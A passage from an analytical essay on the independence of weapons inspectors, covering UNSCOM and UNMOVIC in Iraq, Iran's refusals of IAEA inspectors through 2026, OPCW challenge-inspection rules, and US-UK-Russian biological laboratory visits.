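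Washington argued that UN resolutions had explicitly called on states to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for having the same services guard both its illicit weapons and its regime. The second argument explains why anyone listening for hidden weapons would also hear about Saddam's security, but not why the United States should keep that information for its own use.

On 2 March the Washington Post reported a more serious allegation, citing unnamed American officials; Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises the report. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had allegedly hidden antennas in it to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. This operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's task, and UNSCOM did not know about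 it. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing about the operation.

Neither disclosure showed that UNSCOM's findings were wrong, and Al Hakam was a weapons plant regardless of who was eavesdropping. But the disclosures made Iraq's obstruction harder to interpret. If inspections help an enemy choose bombing targets, even a government with no forbidden weapons has a reason to keep inspectors out of its security offices, so refusing them entry is weaker evidence of guilt.

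On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC); France, Russia and China abstained. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* attributes the change to the allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy.

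### The remedies

The new body's design drew heavily on the work of a panel that the Security Council set up in January 1999 under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, the two bodies whose work it was reviewing. One was Duelfer, who had received the American intercepts. Iraq had no member on the panel but sent it documents stating its views.

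Few outsiders knew enough to judge eight years of inspections, so the panel relied on insiders, who had an interest in finding that their work had succeeded and should continue. The panel found both, reporting that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated" and recommending a monitoring system more intrusive than the old one. Its proposals on staffing and intelligence deserve more trust, because they went against the insiders' interest by implying that UNSCOM had been too close to governments.

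Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman and drew up a plan for it, which the United Nations (2000) issued in April 2000. Most staff would now be UN employees under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. The panel had wanted to limit "cost-free" staff, whose governments pay them, and Blix's plan allowed them only in special circumstances and with his express approval. Specialists on a reserve list would get UN contracts whenever they joined an inspection.

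These contracts changed who paid the inspectors and who could dismiss them, but inspectors kept their nationalities and might still hope to return to a government laboratory. Blix therefore also had to recruit from as many countries as possible. UNMOVIC eventually trained reserve inspectors from more than 50 countries, and found that Iraq could no longer accuse every team of a hidden agenda. However, the people who had made such weapons came from very few states, so a team could not easily have both the widest range of nationalities and the most experience.

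Governments were to give intelligence to the inspectors but receive none in return. Only the chairman and one office would receive it, and the official in charge of that office would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. The office could still ask a government to clarify a tip or tell it what information would be useful. Such requests reveal something about what the inspectors know, so the rule could reduce the flow of information to governments but not stop it. Intelligence services usually expect something in return, at least to hear whether their information was any good, and UNMOVIC accepts that the rule may have discouraged some from sharing.

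Amorim also recommended that inspectors limit their public comments to facts and leave political judgements to the Security Council. This protects inspectors from accusations of campaigning, but it also prevents them from saying publicly what an ambiguous finding implies, while governments can interpret it however they like.

The panel suggested a collegiate body that would provide advice and general oversight and might also hear Iraq's complaints about inspections. A representative of one of the Security Council's non-permanent members might chair it. The College of Commissioners that the UN created was weaker. It met at least every three months to review reports and advise on policy, but Blix himself chaired it. Its members served as individuals, though some voiced national concerns, as UNSCOM's commissioners had.

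The last remedy was a long-term, independent source of money. UNSCOM had one from 1996, when it began to receive 0.8% of the revenue from oil that Iraq sold under UN supervision, and UNMOVIC inherited the arrangement. This funding did not prevent the eavesdropping, since the technicians reportedly hid their antennas the same year. Control over equipment also mattered. UNMOVIC bought most of its own, including commercial satellite images that by 2003 showed details 60 centimetres across, but still borrowed U-2 flights.

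### The cost in experience

By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Those who remained on government contracts had to compete with other applicants for the new UN posts. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, ended up with perhaps a third of its experienced staff.

The new rules were only partly to blame. Inspections had stopped 16 months earlier, and seconded experts had little reason to wait in New York for a new organisation to form. A report from the Washington Institute also describes Blix resisting political pressure from Security Council members who hoped to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control experts out of UNMOVIC. Governments friendly to Iraq could use a rule about independence to exclude the most knowledgeable inspectors.

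UNMOVIC tried to make up for the loss with training. Iraq did not let it in for more than two years, so it had time to train every inspector for several weeks in weapons technology, civilian industry and local customs. But training could not fully replace experience, and once inspections began, the field teams and the analysts who wrote Blix's reports competed for the same few veterans. In the first section's worked example, a friendly expert who buried half her findings was still more informative than an independent novice. No one has shown that UNSCOM's veterans buried findings about Iraq, so the case for keeping more of them on UN contracts was strong.

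### The test of 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq on 27 November 2002, when American forces were already gathering in the region. By the time they left on 18 March 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no UN inspector had visited before. They checked palaces, farms, private homes and military bases, and followed up governments' tips about underground factories and mobile laboratories.

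On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no underground chemical or biological plants and no evidence of forbidden activity involving mobile laboratories. They had found a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq had begun destroying its stock under their supervision. But old questions about anthrax and nerve agent remained open, and he estimated that resolving the main ones would take months. An American-led coalition invaded less than two weeks later.

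UNMOVIC's task was difficult partly because it had inherited UNSCOM's list of missing materials. Inspectors had earlier found a real weapons programme at Al Hakam by following up 20 missing tonnes of growth media. Similar gaps remained in 2003 because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and records and could not prove it. After 1995, governments had some reason to suspect another deception. UNMOVIC concluded that requiring a country to prove a negative leads to unending inspections. It also thought that with more time it could have resolved many issues and produced a more convincing result.

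Critics had suspected UNSCOM of leaning towards the United States. As in the worked example, a bias against the inspected party weakens only accusations. UNMOVIC's greater independence from the United States therefore made any accusation against Iraq more believable to Russia or France, but gave the American government no new reason to believe findings in Iraq's favour.

Clearance by any inspector also does little to change a firm prior belief. The honest inspector in the example clears 30% of violators and 95% of innocent sites. If she clears a site, a government that had put the chance of a violation at 50% should lower it to 24%, but one that had put it at 95% should lower it only to 86%. If the second government also believes that inexperienced inspectors catch only 30% of violations, it should lower its estimate only to 93%. These calculations assume that the government is open to persuasion.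 A government that wants to remove a regime for other reasons may not change its plans whatever the inspectors report. Sellström thinks that Western intelligence agencies had already lost their objectivity in UNSCOM's time because of the ambition to topple Saddam, and that they fed UNSCOM never-ending stories of non-compliance.

Other governments were easier to persuade, or wanted war less. In March 2003 the United States and Britain sought another Security Council resolution to support an invasion, but gave up when they could not win enough votes.

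The invading governments then sent their own inspectors, the Iraq Survey Group, who could go anywhere without Iraqi officials obstructing them. In October 2003 the group's head, David Kay, reported that he had found no such weapons. Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, succeeded him and led work on the group's final report. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) questioned more than sixty people whom a source had linked to mobile biological weapons laboratories, and none gave evidence that the laboratories existed. Many of them had worked on the protein project that had been Al Hakam's cover story. The group had a strong incentive to find weapons that would justify the war, so its failure to find any was hard to dispute. In 2005 an American commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong".

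## Nuclear and chemical inspectors whom states may refuse

UNMOVIC gave its inspectors United Nations contracts so that no government could instruct or dismiss them. IAEA inspectors are also international civil servants, and the agency's Statute has always given them the same protection. But a government can still keep out individual IAEA inspectors, because they can work only in countries that have accepted them by name.

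### Consent to each inspector

Article XII of the IAEA Statute requires the agency only to consult a state before sending inspectors there, but more detailed rules let the state object to individual inspectors. Early IAEA rules allowed this, and so does INFCIRC/153, the model agreement that the IAEA issued in 1971 for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 9 requires the state's consent to each inspector, and paragraph 85 sets out the procedure. The director general sends the state the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the inspector. The state may refuse, or withdraw its acceptance at any later time, without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else.

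The state also learns in advance who is coming. For routine inspections the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others, though it may make some visits unannounced.

A single refusal does little harm if the agency has someone else with the same skills. If a state keeps refusing people and this would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, for "appropriate action", which the model agreement does not define. The Board can call on a state to take any step that is urgent and essential for verification, and it can report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Both powers require a vote by governments, and neither overrides the state's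 refusal of an inspector.

### Iran's removals in 2023

By 2023 Iran had accepted more than 100 IAEA inspectors. Its most sensitive plants enrich uranium in centrifuges, which operators link in groups called cascades. Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a level no other state had reached without making nuclear weapons, though it denied wanting such weapons.

In January 2023 an inspector, a Russian enrichment expert, noticed that Iran had made a subtle change to a cascade without reporting it. The change had caused a spike in enrichment to 83.7%, according to a Reuters report in VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023). Iran later gave the agency information that was "not inconsistent" with its explanation for the 83.7% particles, so the inspector had not exposed a bomb programme. But a less experienced inspector might have missed the change. Iran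 withdrew its approval of the Russian expert later that year.

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several more inspectors. The IAEA would not say how many. One diplomat told Reuters that there were eight, all French or German, and Iran's Tasnim news agency gave the same nationalities in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, spoke of three European countries. The third was presumably Britain, but a diplomat quoted in Al Jazeera's *UN nuclear agency slams Iran for barring inspectors from monitoring program* said the team already had no British or American members.

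Eslami justified the removals by citing the conduct of the inspectors' governments, not of the inspectors themselves, saying that the three countries "regularly demonstrated harsh political behaviors". Iran's foreign ministry likewise accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of misusing the agency for political ends, according to Press TV's *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023). Two days before the removals, the three European governments had announced they would keep their sanctions on Iran.

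In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of his most experienced inspectors for the country. He acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted this but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented". He later objected that Iran was making the agency's technical work hostage to what other governments said. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes the correspondence that followed. Grossi wrote to Eslami on 31 October that the removals risked impeding inspections, which is the condition for taking refusals to the Board. Eslami replied two weeks later that Iran was within its rights and that the supposed risk had no legal basis, but added that he was exploring ways to meet the request. The dispute was still unresolved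 a year later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*.

Losing eight of more than a hundred inspectors may have left the team with little enrichment expertise. The diplomat who gave that number said only one enrichment expert remained on the team, and another diplomat thought the agency probably had fewer than five others with the necessary knowledge. Few countries have such people, and those countries are reluctant to release them.

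A state can substantially weaken inspections by refusing a few experts. Suppose that ten of an agency's 100 inspectors are experts who detect 70% of hidden changes at enrichment plants, while the others detect 10%, and that the ten are just enough to put an expert on every visit. If the state refuses eight of them, the remaining two can cover only a fifth of the visits, and the detection rate falls from 70% to 22%. Under the other assumptions of the first section's worked example, the chance that a cleared site is in violation rises from 7.3% to 17%. Refusing eight of the other 90 inspectors would not have changed that chance.

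Iran's political explanation fits the French and German inspectors, but not the Russian one. A government that wanted less scrutiny of its enrichment plants would have removed much the same people. This doesn't prove that Iran had that motive, because the agency's enrichment experts come from so few countries that a ban on two nationalities was likely to exclude many of them anyway. Since a state doesn't have to justify a refusal, outsiders have little evidence to tell the two motives apart.

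### Accusations of bias and leaking

Iran had a better reason the next time it removed inspectors. On 14 May 2025, two inspectors at Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain, left for Vienna with some pages of a document that should have stayed at the site. The pages partly described the plant's interior. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls this an oversight that the agency regretted, and says the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. The agency returned them on 26 May. Iran withdrew its approval of both inspectors in August, and the agency protested that they had not breached confidentiality.

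On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June, bombing Fordow. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

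Iranian officials accused Grossi of siding with Israel. According to The Media Line's *UN Nuclear Inspectors Return to Iran*, one hardline newspaper demanded his execution as an Israeli agent, and Austria placed him under round-the-clock protection. A Savage Minds blog post, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, reports a charge that he passed sensitive information about Iranian facilities to the United States and Israel, but offers no evidence for it.

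An attacker might not have needed a leak, because the agency's regular reports to governments name the enrichment plants and give the size of the uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. The United States is on the Board that receives these reports. The model agreement also allows the agency to give the Board specific information about a country when the agency's work requires it. Governments need these details to judge whether Iran is complying, but a hostile government can also use them to choose targets, and Iran cannot prevent that by refusing individual inspectors.

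Iran also complained that the agency never condemned the strikes. On the day Israel attacked, Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and cited resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law. Iran wanted him to go beyond this statement of principle and blame the attackers.

### The dispute over inspections in 2026

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for information on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

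When the attacks began, the stockpile included an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency's standard is to check such material every month. In February 2026 it saw on satellite images regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency asked to inspect the tunnels and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a wider war.

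In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium with IAEA supervision. The two governments soon disagreed about whether Iran had accepted inspections at all. Matthew Sharp, a former American official, told RFE/RL that inspectors would need to measure the uranium before Iran diluted it, because they could not easily tell from the diluted product how much Iran had started with or whether it had kept some back. The truce did not last, and each later attempt at talks stalled.

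On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Before the vote, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible", and that treaty law excuses a state from obligations it cannot perform. He pointed out that the agency had been the first to stop inspecting. He also said that it had never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material, and called its reporting politically influenced.

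Iran's argument that inspection is impossible is plausible for collapsed tunnels that may contain unexploded bombs. It is weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes had not damaged. In 2026 Iran let inspectors into only one of them, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran also withheld written reports on its uranium, which it could have sent without admitting inspectors. Its better reason for withholding them is that disclosing the uranium's location would show the United States and Israel where to strike.

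The model agreement allows the Board to report a state when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. The Board does not need proof of diversion, so Najafi's point about diversion applies the wrong test. The bombing cannot explain the finding of non-compliance, which predates the war, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes.

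The referral has had little practical effect. After the Board's previous referral of Iran, in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto Council action. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore calls action unlikely.

In November Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume under the threat of American attack. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the agency probably wanted to enter the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whatever the agency's intentions, inspectors would learn what had survived, and the United States would read their report. Iran's refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt,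 as Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM was.

Grossi proposed starting with technical talks and a written report on the undamaged facilities, but Iran declined for the time being, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access. On 29 November Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections of threatened sites while it refused to condemn the attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

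### Refusal and managed access under the chemical convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets states refuse individual inspectors, but it restricts when they can. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends every member a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. A member has 30 days after acknowledging the list to object in writing. If it doesn't respond, it has accepted everyone on the list. Under the IAEA's model agreement, by contrast, the state must explicitly accept an inspector.

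A member may object to an approved inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the member cannot remove anybody from that team. These rules would have delayed Iran's removal of inspectors in 2023 by a month but would not have prevented it. If refusals leave the OPCW short of inspectors, its director-general refers the problem to the executive council, which is made up of member governments.

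The convention protects secrets mainly through managed access. During a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand at any site in another, the host may shield papers and equipment. It may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them and, in exceptional cases, admit only some inspectors to a room. The host may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the convention's lists. OPCW inspectors can do this by running their analyser in a blinded mode, in which the software reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals and so doesn't display a company's secret ingredients.

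This method can miss unlisted weapons. A test limited to listed chemicals would not have reported the nerve agents known as Novichoks before 2020, when the members added them to the lists. The convention does require a host that restricts access to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspected violation.

Similarly, Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat explain that a state may require the IAEA to treat a commercially sensitive part of a nuclear plant as a "black box", which routine inspectors normally do not enter. They can still measure the nuclear material that goes in and comes out. Such accounting is harder in chemistry, where a reaction turns one substance into others. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) takes up a recommendation from the IAEA's own advisers that nuclear inspection borrow from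 the chemical convention's challenge inspections, including managed access.

These measures protect secrets whoever the inspector is, so a veto over individuals adds less protection. The veto is mainly useful against an inspector who intends to pass on what she sees, a real danger given what the United States did with UNSCOM. But a government usually can't know which inspector that is, so it judges by nationality, which excludes honest experts and admits spies with other passports. States can also claim that they would never have let inspectors in without some control over who came, and for the treaties of 1968 and 1993 that may well be true.

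Refusing an inspector harms detection more when the inspectorate cannot easily replace that person. Many chemists can check a pesticide plant, so refusing one does little harm. In Iran, the veto weakened detection much more than it protected secrets, because few people could replace the enrichment experts and their successors would see the same plants. A rule that postponed each removal until the agency had found an equally skilled replacement would still protect most secrets and would do less harm to detection. In the meantime, the state could escort the inspector it distrusted, as the model agreement already allows.

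### An observer who does not inspect

In a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, no national of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, who may be its own national or a third state's. The observer travels to the site, may contact her government's embassy throughout and can make recommendations to the inspectors. The inspectors must keep her informed of what they are doing and finding, but they decide how far to follow her advice.

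The accusing state often knows the most about the suspected violation, and its observer can tell the inspectors which building to look at. If they ignore an obvious lead, the observer can tell her government, which may send the executive council its own assessment alongside the final report. The inspectors still decide the findings. If the observer has watched the inspection and does not dispute a clearance, it is more convincing than one from the inspectors alone, for the same reason that a hostile inspector's clearance was strong evidence in the first section's example.

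The accused state keeps some control too. It decides how much of the site the observer may enter. It should normally accept her but may refuse, and the final report must record a refusal, so other governments can judge it for themselves. Unlike the refusal of an IAEA inspector, refusing the observer leaves the team of experts unchanged, and the inspection goes ahead without the accuser's witness.

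Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work, because no member requested one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A member that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors clear the accused state, and a challenge in return. The executive council can block an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous or abusive.

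### The removal of José Bustani

Governments that cannot choose the inspectors may still be able to remove the person who directs them. In 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, until May 2005. Early in 2002 the United States began pressing for his departure, accusing him of financial mismanagement and a confrontational style. Bustani believed, and American officials denied, that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the American case for war.

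The members met in a special session in April 2002 and dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The required two-thirds majority excluded abstentions, so the motion passed although fewer than half of the states taking part had voted for it.

Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected this argument and set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that if governments could dismiss international officials at their discretion, those officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. It found the accusations against him vague and criticised the lack of procedural safeguards. The tribunal awarded him his salary for the rest of the term, minus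 his other earnings, and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

The ruling established that the head of an inspectorate has a legal right to finish a fixed term, but it came 15 months after Bustani's dismissal, too late to protect his independence in office. Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, director-general since July 2002, kept the post. The compensation came out of the OPCW's budget, so the governments that had voted for the dismissal paid only their usual shares, and those that had opposed it also had to contribute.

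## Visits to biological laboratories suspected of weapons work

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, whereas the nuclear and chemical inspectorates have permanent staff and lists of approved inspectors. A government that suspects a foreign laboratory can request consultations, complain to the UN Security Council or negotiate a visit. For each visit, governments have to decide who will go, what they may see and who will write the report.

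Visitors also have the difficult task of judging intent, as *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (Hunger and Zmorzynska, 2011) points out. The convention bans anything relevant to biological weapons unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. It doesn't ban particular germs or machines. To judge intent, visitors can compare the laboratory with what its government has said about it in the annual declarations that parties are supposed to exchange. These declarations, called confidence-building measures, are not legally binding.

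### Russian, British and American visits

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. He had worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet Union founded in 1973 as cover for the programme. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint American and British team to visit some of Biopreparat's institutes.

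The governments classified the teams' reports, so the fullest public account comes from David Kelly (not the nuclear inspector Robert Kelley), who ran microbiology at Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down until 1992 and joined every visit. His chapter *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) gives the accusers' side, but other evidence supports its central charge. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Kantajan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who took part in the first visits on the Soviet side, later defected and confirmed that his side had deceived the visitors.

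The accusing governments sent a mix of diplomats, technical experts and intelligence specialists. The first team had at most 15 people, including interpreters, and was largely inexperienced in arms control inspection. Long negotiations over access gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsova, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

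Gorbachev had asked for nothing in return for his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to make visits of their own. A Soviet team toured four American sites in December 1991 and found derelict fermenters and weapons-filling lines from a programme that had ended in 1969. The team claimed the United States had mothballed its capability.

In September 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia, Britain and the United States formalized the visits in the Trilateral Agreement. Russia would open any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets, and could visit sites in the other two countries. Under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, experts would look for equipment or "excess capacity" that did not fit a site's stated purpose. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the communique described visits with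 "unlimited access", samples, staff interviews and video recording. In May 1993, however, negotiators agreed to limit sampling and recording and to allow managed access.

| Date | Visitors | Sites | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes in Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsova and Leningrad | Closed rooms and implausible explanations |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three American military sites and a vaccine contractor | Remains of the pre-1969 programme |
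| October 1993 | American and British | Veterinary institute in Pokrov, chemical plant in Berdsk | Signs of weapons work since 1975 |
| January 1994 | American and British | Chemical plant in Omutninsk, Obolensk again | Similar signs at Omutninsk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Pfizer plants in Vigo and Groton, government animal disease centre on Plum Island | At Vigo, a derelict anthrax weapons plant from the 1940s |
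| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool | No prohibited work, according to Kelly |

The first event under the agreement was a Russian inquiry, ordered by Yeltsin, into the Leningrad institute where Pasechnik had worked. Senior Russian academics met there for four days in November 1992, with American and British observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian members watched, so the inquiry's conclusion that nothing untoward was going on at the institute carried little weight. The observers thought the inquiry superficial.

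The American and British teams did better on their own two trips. A minister told the UK Parliament that these took place on 5–16 October 1993 and 10–21 January 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams saw large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for filling weapons. Some areas had much stronger containment than the current work required. Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991 but produced no "smoking gun" and could not establish whether Russia had stopped.

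A dispute over site boundaries limited what the teams could see. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site. The agreement allowed only four visits per round, so the teams would have had to give up a visit elsewhere to inspect a neighbouring organisation.

The visitors relied heavily on defectors and satellite images to judge what their hosts told them. Kelly concedes that this intelligence may have influenced their technical assessments. Western experts later disagreed about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival, and outsiders could not check their claims because the evidence was secret.

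### Why the visits stopped

By spring 1994 the three governments were arguing mainly about the rules for visits and about access to military laboratories, which Russia never granted. New rules limited each visit to two days and required all sides to agree on its objectives. The United States and Britain gave Russia confidential accounts of their old weapons programmes. Russia described its own programme in October 1994, but the other two governments found the presentation inadequate.

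The Western governments also had other business with Russia that seemed easier to settle. Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American Secretary of State in April 1996 and got no reply. Kelly blames a lack of collective resolve, so Russian obstruction was only part of the reason the process ended.

The right to return visits helped keep the process going and may have made Russian institute directors more willing to admit foreigners. But it also let Russia turn attention to Western sites and exposed private companies to a dispute between governments. Unlike the Russian sites, which were state institutes, several of the Western sites belonged to drug companies with competitors.

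### Pfizer and the American position

Drug companies can lose a great deal if a rival learns which strain of a microbe they use or how they grow it. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits came at 48 hours' notice. Kelly thinks they were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's commercial interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

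Evans Medical had a more comfortable visit. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and advisers from the British foreign and defence ministries helped it show this. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the contrast suggests that preparation and government help can make inspection less frightening.

The industry's reaction mattered because governments were discussing how to add verification to the convention. They negotiated a protocol for this purpose from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. According to Kelly, opposition from Pfizer and later from the industry's trade association contributed to the rejection.

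It was probably not the main cause. Hunger and Zmorzynska record that American officials had called the convention "not effectively verifiable" in 1991, well before the Pfizer visits. In September 1994, seven months after the visits, American officials supported negotiating a legally binding regime with mandatory measures. The American government also had its own secrets. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said that it had left some of its defensive biological research out of its annual declarations.

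The United States later proposed that international teams investigate only suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, with the investigated state controlling the area. The European Union wanted investigators to be able to enter suspicious facilities too. In December 2001, less than two hours before the end of a conference, the American delegation proposed terminating the mandate for the protocol talks, and the conference adjourned for almost a year.

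### An inspection plan from industry

In CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a group of American drug and biotechnology experts argued that inspectors could check their industry without learning its secrets, and set out a plan for trial inspections. The 14 participants had more than 330 years of industry experience between them. Two had inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq, and one of them had also done so in the Soviet Union. A third had represented American chemical companies in the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, paid for the project.

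The trial would last five days. Inspectors would first tour the plant, examine its collection of microbe strains and take a sample of the final product. They would then review its records, interview managers and production staff, and check the answers against each other. Throughout, they would look for departures from normal scientific and industrial practice, and ask whether the plant made sense as a business. This approach depends on inspectors who have run such plants, since others might not notice that a company was buying too much growth medium for what it sold.

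Companies could black out confidential information unrelated to the convention. A violator might black out incriminating records on the same grounds, but it would also have to keep up a false account for five days and make its purchasing, production and staff records agree with one another, which is much harder than deleting a page.

The sampling rule is weaker because the first trial and routine inspections of factories would automatically include only a sample of the final product. The experts considered sampling the strongest tool for finding a "smoking gun", apart from studying documents. A sample of the final product helped expose Al Hakam because its insecticide did not work. But a factory that made a genuine vaccine and used the same fermenters for weapons at other times would pass the test.

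The experts' interests make one of their two main conclusions more credible than the other. Drug companies had good reason to say inspection was impossible, so insiders who said it could work were arguing against their industry's apparent interest. But CSIS had recruited people who doubted the usual view that the convention cannot be verified, and their colleagues may not have agreed. The experts' limits on samples and documents deserve more suspicion, because these limits protect companies as well as secrets.

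The group wanted to test all this in trials, beginning with simple ones at companies that volunteered. Such trials would show how much inspections disrupt a business and how often inspectors suspect an innocent one. Unless the organisers planted evidence for inspectors to find, the trials would show less about detection, because a company with a weapons programme would be unlikely to volunteer.

### The Lugar Center

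While the convention still had no inspectors, some governments began inviting foreign experts to look at their laboratories. France held the first of these peer review visits in 2013. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes later ones, such as a 2016 visit to an institute in Munich that does military defence research. The fifth visit, in Georgia in November 2018, was the first to follow a campaign of public accusations.

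The Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi diagnoses infectious diseases and stores dangerous microbes for Georgia. The United States paid for it under a programme to secure former Soviet weapons materials and expertise, and it began operating in 2013. Georgia now owns and runs it. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, an American military medical institute, rents space there, and nine American military personnel worked at the centre in 2018.

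Russia had long questioned why the American military worked in such laboratories. In October 2018 Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's biological defence troops, alleged that illegal experiments at the Lugar Center had killed more than 73 people, according to Agenda.ge's *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center* (2018).

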